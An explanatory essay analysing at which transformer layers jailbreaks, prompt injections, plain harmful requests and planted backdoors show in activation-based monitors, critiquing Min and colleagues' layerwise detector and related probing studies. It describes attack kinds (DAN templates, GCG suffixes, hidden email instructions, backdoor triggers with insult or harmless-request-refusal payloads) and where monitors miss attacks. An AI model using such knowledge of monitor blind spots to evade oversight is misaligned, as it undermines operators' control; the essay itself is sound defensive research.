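# At which layers adversarial inputs, harmful content and backdoors show in a transformer's activations

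## Transformer layers, the kinds of attack, and how detection is measured

A large language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. An operator can use them to monitor prompts without relying on the wording. The operator records the activations for ordinary prompts, works out what is normal at each layer, and flags any prompt whose activations look different, before the model has produced a word. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports that adversarial wording disturbs the early layers, harmful content and injected instructions the middle layers, and planted backdoors the late layers. It also reports that one score over all layers catches all of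 these attacks. Both claims are harder to test than they look, partly because "where in the stack" can mean several things.

### From the prompt to the first word of the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe this running vector as a shared channel that every component draws from and adds to. Counting layers from 0, and writing $h_\ell$ for one token's vector as it enters layer $\ell$, the rule is

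$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention and $m_\ell$ from its feed-forward network. The vector that comes out of a layer is the token's hidden state at that depth. It equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

Attention moves information between tokens by building $a_\ell$ as a weighted mixture of material from other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. In these models, attention draws only on the current position and those before it (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so the last token of the prompt is the only one whose vector can take in material from the whole prompt. This token also determines the answer's first word. The model rescales its final-layer vector and multiplies it by a matrix that turns it into a probability for every possible next token (*A Geometric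 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). Most detectors therefore look at the last-token position.

Some of them measure the hidden state there, while Min and colleagues measure the inter-layer difference, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$, which by the rule above equals $a_\ell + m_\ell$, the layer's own contribution. This choice affects any statement about depth. If layer 4 adds a telltale component and no later layer cancels it, the component is still present in the hidden state at layer 25. The inter-layer difference shows it only at layer 4, unless later layers react to it.

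Chat models add a complication that is easy to miss. Between the user's text and the answer sits a short piece of fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call this the template region and note that it stays the same whatever the user typed. If every prompt ends in the same template, then every prompt has the same last token, and the last token's embedding $h_0$ is identical for a cooking question and for an attack. (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the open models that appear most often in this research, bring in a token's position through attention rather than by adding it to the embedding, so prompt length doesn't break the identity.) For two prompts $x$ and $x'$, the difference at the last token after layer 0 is

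$$h_1(x) - h_1(x') = [a_0(x) - a_0(x')] + [m_0(x) - m_0(x')]$$

The feed-forward term depends only on $h_0 + a_0$, so if attention's output is the same for both prompts, the second bracket is also zero. The feed-forward network can enlarge or reshape a difference but can't create one, so any early-layer signal at that position must have come through attention.

This somewhat weakens the natural explanation of early signals, which is that strange tokens disrupt the model's initial processing. They may well do so at their own positions, but at the last position the attention of layer 0 can only mix the raw embeddings of earlier tokens, before any layer has put them in context. A difference there reflects which tokens the prompt contains, and perhaps how many, so detecting it is not the same as detecting an attack. Without the template, the last token may itself be part of the attacker's text,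 and an early signal could then reflect only an unusual final token.

A harmful request that the model is about to grant can look harmless at the last token of the prompt, where most detectors read activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, compared that token, which comes at the end of the template, with the last token of the user's instruction. Hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. *HARC* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method for safer models, starts from the same separation.

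### The attacks

A plain harmful request is one that the model should refuse, with no added text. A harmless stand-in would be a pupil typing only "write my essay on Hamlet" to a model that refuses to write school essays.

A jailbreak is the same request in wording that gets the model to comply. The pupil might add a role-play template telling the model that it is now a ghostwriter with no rules. The best-known such template is DAN, short for "do anything now". Or the pupil might append an optimized suffix, a string of gibberish that a search program, usually Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), has picked token by token to make the model likely to begin with something like "Sure". Min and colleagues tested 200 GCG prompts, 50 DAN prompts and 50 with softer role-play, and added 100 bare harmful requests as a control. Without the bare requests, they couldn't have told whether a detector was responding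 to a jailbreak's odd wording or to its harmful content.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an innocent user asks the model to process. In an example from Min and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant for the amount in a message about a $600 payment, but the attacker has buried an instruction in the message to write the answer in a cipher.

Backdoors are planted earlier, during training, when someone teaches the model to behave in a particular way whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and to behave normally otherwise. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberately harmless case, the Gaperon family of open models, whose makers planted a sequence of three Latin words that switches the output from English to French or German. Min and colleagues tested triggers ranging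 from a single inserted token to a sentence structure or writing style, so a text filter may have nothing to catch.

Jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections change only the input. A backdoor changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and takes effect only when the input contains a trigger. Min and colleagues tested jailbreaks and injections on unmodified models, and backdoors on copies that they had fine-tuned to contain them. If a backdoor shows up at a later layer than a jailbreak, the difference could come from the fine-tuning as well as from the kind of attack.

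### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector of this kind gives each prompt a score and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen using a calibration set of clean examples. Min and colleagues use 200 examples and set the threshold so that about 10 percent of clean prompts should score above it.

Suppose we then run the detector on 200 new clean prompts and 200 attack prompts. It flags 26 of the clean ones, so its false positive rate is 26/200, or 13 percent. It flags 190 of the attack prompts and misses 10, so the residual attack success rate is 10/200, or 5 percent, if all 10 of those attacks work. Often some don't. One of the backdoors Min and colleagues tested in Llama-3 succeeded on only 78 percent of triggered prompts without any detector, so a residual rate is of little use without the attack's original success rate for comparison.

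Estimates from samples this small are also imprecise. Ten misses in 200 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 9 percent, and in a set of 50 DAN prompts, a single prompt changes the result by two percentage points. When attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 13 percent also means that most blocked prompts are harmless. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are attacks, this detector stops 95 of them and blocks about 13,000 harmless prompts.

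Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare layers or detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With 200 prompts of each kind, there are 40,000 pairs. If the attack prompt has the higher score in 38,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

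However, two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the first ranks 190 of the 200 attack prompts above every clean prompt and the other 10 below every clean prompt. The second ranks 10 of the 200 clean prompts above every attack and the other 190 below every attack. Each ranks 190 × 200 = 38,000 of the 40,000 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.95. An operator who tolerates no false alarms will catch 190 attacks with the first detector and none with the second. If 5 percent false alarms are acceptable, the second is better because it catches all 200 attacks, while the first still catches 190.

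### What "the signal is at layer 20" can mean

Saying that an attack shows at layer 20 can mean that activations depart from normal most strongly there. To find that layer, a researcher uses clean examples to learn what is normal at each layer, then runs attack prompts and measures how far their activations depart from it. Calibrating the detector requires only the clean examples. Which layer stands out depends on how the departure is measured. Min and colleagues divide each dimension of the activation vector by its usual spread, so a small shift in a dimension that rarely varies can count for more than a large shift in one that varies widely.

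It can also mean that a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of hidden states, can tell attack from non-attack at layer 20. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes at every layer of three models, using the last token's hidden state from 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts. The probes separated the two groups well, but they also classified harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous as malicious, so they had learned to detect something slightly different from harm.

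Probe accuracy often has no clear peak across layers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which of two kinds of response a prompt would draw. Their balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Differences of a few hundredths are weak grounds for locating the signal at the best of those later layers. A control probe on a much smaller model, which had never produced the responses in question, still reached 0.72. Much of what the large model's probes detected was therefore evidently a property of the prompts that any competent model would represent.

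Finally, it can mean that changing layer 20 changes what the model does. Researchers usually test this with activation patching, in which they run the model on one prompt, overwrite a chosen vector with the corresponding vector from a run on another prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Leong and colleagues write the effect as $m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r')) - m(x)$, where $r$ is the vector, $r'$ its replacement and $m$ a measure of behaviour such as the probability that the model complies.

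A probe can succeed even when such an intervention has no effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the directions carrying this information did not change accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. Further tests suggested that the deleted information helps steer attention, so the models may still use it. The models have only two layers and one attention head, so the results show that probes and interventions can give different results, but not how often this happens in large models.

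An invented backdoor makes it clear how all three meanings can come apart in one model. Take a model with 32 layers in which three Latin words in the middle of an English prompt switch the answer to French:

- By layer 5, attention has gathered the three words together at the position of the last Latin word. Nothing has reached the end of the prompt.
- At layer 15, an attention head copies a faint marker from there to the last-token position.
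- At layer 28, other heads respond to the marker by adding a large push towards French.

A detector that measures departure from normal at the last-token position peaks at layer 28, where the big addition happens. A probe at the same position works from layer 15 onward, as long as the marker survives. Replacing the last Latin word's hidden state with the one from a prompt with three meaningless Latin words can prevent the switch at any layer from 5 to 14. After that the patch does nothing, because the marker has already moved on. Layers 28, 15 and 5 are therefore all correct answers to where the signal is, depending on the method. Patching the last-token position instead would give another answer, since nothing there matters until layer 15.

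Some real backdoors could fairly be described as either early or late. Lasnier and colleagues found that trigger information in the Gaperon models forms between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers, while heads that carry the switch to French in the 8-billion-parameter version are in layers 27 and 30.

Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether each kind of threat has its own depth, in any of these senses, for a fixed model and prompt format. The second is whether, at the same false-alarm rate, a detector that reads every layer catches more than one that reads a single well-chosen layer.

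## How far activations depart from normal at each layer

Min and colleagues base their claims about early, middle and late layers on how far activations depart from normal, and the way they measure this affects which layer shows the largest departure.

### The score for one layer

The calculation begins with the inter-layer difference at the last token, $\delta_\ell$. From the calibration set, Min and colleagues learn the usual mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of each of its dimensions at that layer. For a new prompt they subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and take the length of the resulting vector:

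$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|_2$$

Statisticians call this a diagonal Mahalanobis distance. "Diagonal" means that it treats every dimension separately and ignores correlations between them.

Raw scores from different layers are not comparable, because clean prompts score higher at some layers than at others. A second standardization deals with this. It uses the mean $\bar{s}_\ell$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_\ell$ of the clean prompts' own scores:

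$$z_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - \bar{s}_\ell}{\hat{\sigma}_\ell}$$

A $z_\ell$ of 3 means the prompt's score is three standard deviations above the clean average for that layer. The final detector combines the values from all layers into one number, but the claims about depth are about individual layers.

Here is an invented example with three dimensions instead of Llama-3-8B's 4,096:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
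|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Clean standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary prompt | 3.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack prompt | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

After standardization, the ordinary prompt becomes (1, −1, 0), with length √2, or about 1.4, and the attack prompt becomes (0.5, 0, 4), with length √16.25, or about 4.0. If this length averages 1.6 across clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.7, then $z$ is −0.3 for the ordinary prompt and 3.5 for the attack. Without dividing by each dimension's spread, the ordinary prompt would be farther from the clean mean than the attack, at 1.12 versus 0.64. Nearly all of the attack's score comes from a shift of 0.4 in the third dimension, which hardly varies among clean prompts. Min and colleagues argue that misbehaviour shows most clearly in such dimensions.

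The score measures the size of a deviation but not its direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical clean prompt scores about 64, the square root of 4,096, because its squared standardized deviation averages 1 per dimension. An attack that moves the activations by a normal amount in an unusual direction also scores about 64, so the score can't distinguish it from a clean prompt, though a probe could still detect it.

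The score also depends on how much activations vary across clean prompts at that layer. When clean prompts share a chat template, their last-token activations may have small standard deviations in layer 0, so a shift that would be trivial in a higher layer may produce a large $z$.

### Models, attacks and reference prompts

Min and colleagues used four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B with 32 layers, Qwen2.5-7B with 28, Gemma-2-9B with 42 and Qwen2.5-14B with 48. They planted the backdoors with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

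Each backdoor had one of two payloads. On a triggered prompt, the model either answered "You are stupid!" or refused a harmless request with a stock apology. There were seven kinds of trigger:

- the made-up word "BadMagic"
- the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start
- the phrase "Current year: 2024"
- a particular sentence structure
- mock-archaic English, with words such as "hath" and "forsooth"
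- one trigger out of several possible ones
- several triggers scattered through the same prompt

The researchers trained one backdoored model for each of the 56 combinations of seven triggers, two payloads and four models, and tested each on about 200 clean and 200 triggered prompts. Two were defective because they also produced the backdoor's output on clean prompts. The paper's headline success rates exclude these two, but its depth counts include them.

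The injection tests, like the jailbreak tests, ran on unmodified models. They used 100 emails and 100 programming questions, each in a clean version, a version with a hidden text instruction and a version with a snippet of malicious code.

The clean examples used to define normal activations also differed between tests. They were general instructions for backdoors and jailbreaks, but for injections they were other clean items from the same email or programming task, because a detector calibrated on general instructions doesn't transfer to those settings.

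### The reported depths

Activations deviated most from normal at layers 0 to 5 for suffix and template jailbreaks, at layers 3 to 12 for softer role-play, and at layers 12 to 23 for plain harmful requests.

The comparison between suffix jailbreaks and plain harmful requests is the best evidence for any of the layer bands. It uses the same models, clean reference and statistic for both, and the suffixes are added to harmful requests of the same kind as the plain ones. Adding a gibberish suffix moves the largest deviation from around the middle layers to the first ones. The harmful content may still cause a smaller deviation in later layers.

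However, the ranges pool models of different depths, so layers 12 to 23 are not the middle third of every model. Layer 12 is in the first third of Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5-14B but in the middle third of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, which have fewer layers. Layer 23 is in the middle third of the first two models and the last third of the other two.

For backdoors, Min and colleagues calculated the AUROC of $s_\ell$ at every layer and averaged it within each third of a model's layers. They also recorded where the best layer fell for each of the 14 backdoors per model.

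| Model | Mean AUROC: early | Middle | Late | Best layer: early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Late layers have the highest average in all four models, but in Llama-3 they exceed the middle layers by only 0.014. Half of Llama-3's backdoors peak in the middle third and three peak early, two of them at layer 3. Across all four models, 34 of 56 peaks are late, 19 are in the middle and 3 are early. Peaks therefore tend to be late, fairly strongly so in Gemma-2, but monitoring only the last third would miss the best layer in about two out of five cases.

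A few of the counts also depend on where the boundaries are. Three of Qwen2.5-7B's five middle peaks are at layer 9, the first layer of its middle third. If the boundary were one layer higher, that model would also have three backdoors that peak early.

### Whether the results form three bands

The paper links its middle band to prompt injections in the introduction and main results, but to harmful content in the jailbreak appendix, based on the plain requests. Both could be true, but the scheme would then have four kinds of input, two of which share the middle band.

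The bands are also based on different statistics. The backdoor peaks are the layers with the highest AUROC, while the jailbreak peaks are the layers with the largest deviation in $z$. These two measures can peak at different layers on the same data. Suppose that at layer 3 every attack prompt has $z = 4$ and no clean prompt exceeds 3. At layer 20, half of the attack prompts have $z = 20$ and the other half look like clean prompts. The AUROC is higher at layer 3 (1.0, compared with about 0.75 at layer 20), but the average deviation is larger at layer 20 (about 10, compared with 4 at layer 3).

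For injections, Min and colleagues used a different quantity. They took the $z$ of an email with the injection, subtracted the $z$ of the same email without it, and averaged the differences over 100 pairs. The subtraction removes whatever the email itself contributes. They compared jailbreaks with unrelated instructions instead, so the jailbreak profile reflects every difference between a harmful role-play prompt and an everyday instruction, including length. They checked for a length effect in the text injections and found that longer ones raise the overall score less, but they reported no such check for jailbreaks.

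The injection results fit a middle band of layers poorly. The paper lists the three layers with the largest shift for each model and task. For hidden text instructions, it labels four of the eight lists wholly or partly late. In Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest layer is 41 for emails and 47, the last layer, for programming questions. The results for malicious code fit better, because none of the eight lists has a late label.

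However, those labels are looser than the thirds in the backdoor table. The backdoor totals are correct only if layer 9 of Llama-3 counts as early, yet a list whose top layer is 9 is labelled "mid". If we apply the backdoor table's thirds to all 16 lists, the top layer is in the middle third in nine lists, the late third in five and the early third in two.

Perhaps the text injections peak late because their instructions require a different answer, for instance one in cipher, and that change has to reach the layers that determine the first word. A code snippet that the model ignores would not have this effect. Gemma-2 doesn't fit this explanation, because its text injections peak in the middle layers for both tasks.

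The comparison also mixes fine-tuned and unmodified models. A fairer test would run every kind of attack through the same backdoored model, with the same clean prompts and the same statistic. It would also run the triggers through the unmodified model. "BadMagic" is an unusual word even without a backdoor, and only this control would separate the effect of the unusual word from that of the backdoor.

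The mock-archaic trigger gives some indirect evidence that unusual wording doesn't always show most strongly in early layers. It changes the wording of the whole prompt, yet six of the eight backdoors that use it peak in late layers and two in middle layers. The fine-tuned response may add a later signal that is stronger than the early one, in which case the peak marks the largest signal rather than the layer where the attack first becomes visible.

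### Whether the planted answers explain the late peaks

A backdoor in this study always leads to nearly the same words. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to produce the first of these words, and the final layers are closest to that choice. The clean reference prompts are ordinary instructions whose answers begin in many ways and hardly ever with an insult, so a strong push towards "You are stupid!" should look abnormal in late layers whatever caused it. A user who openly asked for an answer beginning with those words might cause much the same deviation without a backdoor.

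Some results suggest that the payload affects the depth at which a backdoor shows. In Qwen2.5-14B, six of the seven insult backdoors peak at layers 43 to 45, and the seventh is the defective one. The refusal backdoors, which use the same seven kinds of trigger, peak at layers 27 to 38. In Llama-3, the best layer for the "Discussing OpenAI" trigger is 28 with the insult payload and 3 with the refusal payload. Each backdoor was trained only once, so we can't tell how much of that gap is chance, but the trigger alone clearly doesn't determine the depth.

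Backdoors with the same payload can also peak at different layers. In Gemma-2, seven insult backdoors all produce the same sentence, but four peak at layers 26 to 28 and three at layer 41. Output alone doesn't easily explain the results for plain harmful requests either. Chat models usually refuse these requests with much the same apology that the refusal backdoors produce, yet the requests deviate most at layers 12 to 23, while Gemma-2's refusal backdoors peak at layers 32 to 40. This comparison is only suggestive because the results come from different models and use different statistics.

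I think the fixed payloads move the peaks to later layers but don't explain all of them. Testing backdoors whose answers vary would show how much the payloads contribute. The language switch in the Gaperon models is one such backdoor, since it doesn't fix the content of the answer.

### Other measures of departure

In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Hidden State Forensics. In one experiment, they ran 100 normal and 100 attack prompts through Llama-2-7b-chat. At each layer, they counted the active neurons (activation values above 0.2) and divided the attack count by the normal count. The ratio was stable at many layers but rose sharply in the attention or feed-forward part of a few.

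That supports the idea that an attack disturbs some layers much more than others. It is weaker evidence on whether each threat shows at its own depth. A ratio also tends to be higher in layers where few neurons are normally active. Going from 2 active neurons to 4 gives a ratio of 2, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 gives only 1.1.

To build a detector, Zhou and colleagues rank the layers by how much their activations differ between normal and attack prompts. At each layer, they average the activations for each group of prompts and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is low when the averages point in different directions. They keep the layers with the lowest similarity and train a classifier on their activations, separately for jailbreaks, backdoors and false answers. Choosing the layers and training the classifier both require labelled attacks, so only the ratio profile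 resembles the unsupervised approach of Min and colleagues.

How many layers the detector needed depended on how much it recorded from each. One version records only the number of active neurons in each selected layer, which is so little information that it needs many layers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, its average accuracy in the jailbreak test fell from 98.9 percent with half of the layers to 84.5 percent with an eighth of them, and its accuracy on suffix attacks fell from 98 to 66 percent. Another version records the full activation vector at the last token, and its average accuracy stayed above 99 percent with an eighth of the layers.

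Zhou and colleagues also infer from such tests that jailbreaks have more dispersed effects in Llama-3.1-8B than in their other three models. Reducing the layers used from half to a quarter lowered the count-based detector's accuracy by 4.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 in Llama-2-7b-chat and less in the other two. A difference of 1.4 points seems weak evidence about where the signal is.

A study from June 2026 used a quite different signal, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, took hidden states from partway up the stack and multiplied them by the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. This technique, the logit lens, gives a provisional prediction at every layer and every token position. They then computed the entropy of each prediction,

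$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_{v} p_t^{(\ell)}(v)\,\log p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$$

where $p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s provisional prediction at position $t$ gives to token $v$. Entropy is low when the prediction favours one token and high when it is spread over many.

They found the trend from the beginning of the prompt to the end most useful. If the entropies at four successive tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, two of the three steps go down, so the downward "monotonicity" is 2/3. Kendall's τ instead compares all six pairs of positions. One pair rises and five fall, which gives (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67.

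Roughly 69 percent of the way through the layers, monotonicity separated harmful from harmless prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.941 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 in Gemma-7b. Entropy fell more strongly for harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3, but rose more strongly for them in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues trained no classifier, but they used held-out data to fix the direction for each model, so the method still needs some labelled examples.

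The paper's title mentions jailbreaks, but its harmful prompts are mostly plain harmful requests. The natural comparison is therefore with the control in the other study, which deviated most at layers 12 to 23. Nikolenko and colleagues highlight layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, which is within that range. They call it intermediate, but it is late if the layers are divided into thirds, so two papers that both say "middle" may mean different layers.

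The profile also changes with the statistic. These are AUROCs in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the same six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets:

| Statistic of the entropy | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over tokens | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.603 | 0.712 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Monotonicity | 0.577 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.865 |
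| Kendall's τ | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| Mean over tokens | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.725 | 0.663 | 0.738 | 0.912 |

For the same model and prompts, the best layer depends on the measure, so the table doesn't give a single depth for harmful content. The best layer is the first for the maximum, the last for the mean, and layer 26 for both trend measures. Monotonicity does nearly as well at layer 4 as at its best layer. The maximum's result at layer 0 may partly reflect prompt length, since a longer prompt has more chances to contain a very uncertain position.

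The result is also hard to read as a signal of harm because it reversed when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the everyday harmless prompts with borderline ones, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The mean AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 in Llama, 0.347 in Qwen3 and 0.436 in Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmless prompts tended to look more harmful than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is composed, not to whether it is harmful. The other study also used general instructions for comparison, so the middle-layer deviation it found for plain harmful requests could also reflect how the prompts were composed.

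### The contrast with image classifiers

Earlier research on image recognition had already suggested that attacks show in late layers. An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) reports that the deepest layers separate such images from normal ones best. Its detector uses autoencoders, small networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal activations and that rebuild abnormal ones poorly.

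Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, followed the growth of the disturbance from stage to stage. They compared a clean image $x$ with an altered copy $x'$ and calculated the difference in activations at stage $k$, adjusted for the number of dimensions $D_k$:

$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon}$$

Here $z_k$ is the vector of activations at stage $k$ (not the standardized score used earlier), $A_k$ is the growth from one stage to the next, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $d$ is 0.01, 0.01, 0.012 and 0.36 at four successive stages, the growth factors are about 1, 1.2 and 30, and the last accounts for over 90 percent of their sum.

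Real attacks look somewhat like this. The researchers used random crops, flips and noise to set an upper bound on normal growth at each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, at least one step exceeded its bound for 87.5 percent of attacked images, compared with 3.6 percent of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest step made up about 70 percent of the total. In ten of the combinations, the largest step most often came at the last convolutional stage or at the output. In the other two, both VGG classifiers trained on ImageNet, it came at the first step.

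The usual late growth follows from the attacker's constraints. The disturbance has to start small, because an attack in these experiments could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3 percent, but it has to end large enough to change the classifier's answer. It must therefore grow somewhere in between, and the early layers can remain almost undisturbed until it does. The VGG results show that this growth can also happen earlier.

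Text attackers can't make the equivalent of a 3 percent change, because they have to replace, add or remove whole tokens, and each new token brings its own embedding vector. A gibberish suffix is therefore a large disturbance at its own positions before the first layer runs. Attention can carry some of that disturbance to the last token immediately, so it can show there without being amplified by later layers.

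The size of the disturbance at the last token should depend on how much of the prompt is abnormal. If attention in layer 0 spread its weight evenly, a 20-token suffix on a 40-token request would contribute a third of the attention output there, while a one-token trigger in a 200-token prompt would contribute half a percent. The trigger would then resemble an adversarial image, with a faint disturbance at the start that later layers amplify, in this case because fine-tuning trained them to.

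This could explain why suffixes deviate early and most backdoors late, without assuming that each threat has its own stage. But it is only a conjecture. Real attention is far from even, and in Llama-3 the best layer for the insult backdoor, which is triggered by the single word "BadMagic", is layer 3. One test would be to surround a suffix jailbreak with increasing amounts of harmless text. If the early deviation depends on the share of strange tokens, it should fade as the harmless text grows.

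## What classifiers trained on single layers can read

A probe can catch attacks that a deviation score misses, but it must be trained on labelled attacks and labelled harmless prompts. It learns whatever separates the two sets, which may be length, topic or format, so it is hard to tell from probe results at which layers the attacks themselves show.

### How a probe produces a curve over depth

Researchers usually run a few hundred labelled prompts through the model and save the last-token hidden state at every layer. For a layer with hidden state $h$, a linear probe computes

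$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$, one per dimension, and the offset $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless prompts. The language model doesn't change. Each layer gets its own probe, and plotting the probes' accuracy against layer number gives the curve.

Only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative, because a probe with 4,096 weights and 350 training prompts can almost always sort the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. But holding out a random part of the data doesn't remove shortcuts. If all the attacks come from one source and all the harmless prompts from another, the probe can score well on the held-out prompts by telling the sources apart.

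In an invented example, a hidden state has only two dimensions, one tracking how long the prompt is and the other how harmful. The harmful prompts in the training data happen to be longer. The table gives the gap between the averages of the harmful and harmless prompts, in units of the spread within each group.

| | Length gap | Harm gap | Probe accuracy | Score of a long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
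| Layer 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 98% | +7.9 (flagged) |
| Layer 16 | 2 | 4 | 99% | −6.0 (not flagged) |

If the two dimensions vary independently within each group, the best linear probe weights each dimension by the gap between the groups and puts the threshold halfway between them. A prompt that scores above zero is classified as harmful. At layer 2, a long harmless prompt lies 2 above the midpoint on length and 0.25 below it on harm, so it scores 4 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.25, or about 7.9, and is misclassified. At layer 16 it scores 2 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −6 and is classified correctly. Accuracy barely changes between the two layers, although only the layer 16 probe relies mainly on harm.

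### Early layers or middle layers

Two studies from 2024 seemed to find the distinction between malicious and normal prompts at different depths. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found it in the early layers. They trained two simple classifiers at every layer of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. Accuracy was close to chance on the embeddings, approached 80 percent after layer 0 and passed 95 percent within a few more layers.

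Chance performance on the embeddings is expected with the shared chat template, because every prompt then ends in the same token. The researchers also tested, with the template, whether the classifiers could tell apart jailbreaks, plain malicious prompts and normal prompts. Both classifiers got about a third right on the embeddings, which is chance level.

The steepness of the rise after that depended partly on the classifier. In the second version of Mistral-7B, the linear SVM scored 32 percent after layer 0, no better than guessing, while the neural network reached 97 percent on the same hidden states. The SVM didn't pass 95 percent until layer 3. The information the neural network used was therefore present from layer 0, and the SVM's curve shows only when it was in a form that this SVM could use. Scale may be part of the reason, because an SVM with default settings can fail when all the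 activation values are very small.

The probes did about as well on base models, which have had no safety training, as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training. But the malicious prompts came from three published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. A probe could therefore do well by distinguishing the prompts by author or topic, and a base model represents both.

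In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) traced the distinction between normal and malicious prompts to a small set of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model, which they called safety layers. They compared the last-token vectors of pairs of prompts. In the first layers, a normal prompt was about as similar to a malicious one as to another normal one, and the similarities began to differ only in later layers. To find where the safety layers begin and end, they scaled the weights of candidate layers and counted how many harmless prompts the model then refused.

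Both results can hold because similarity and probe accuracy measure different things. For example, a normal prompt with the vector (10, −0.5) and a malicious one with (10, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 99.75/100.25, or 0.995. A probe can still separate such prompts perfectly if the second dimension varies little within each group. If later layers stretch the vectors to (10, −5) and (10, 5), the similarity falls to 0.6. A similarity measure would then place the distinction at the later layer, even though a probe would already find it at the earlier one.

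Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers. Words with a positive or negative tone, depending on whether the prompt was normal or malicious, appeared only at around layers 16 to 24, which run from the middle third of the model into the last. Base models didn't show this pattern. So the early layers already contain information that correlates with harm, and in chat models the later layers turn it into preparation for an answer or a refusal.

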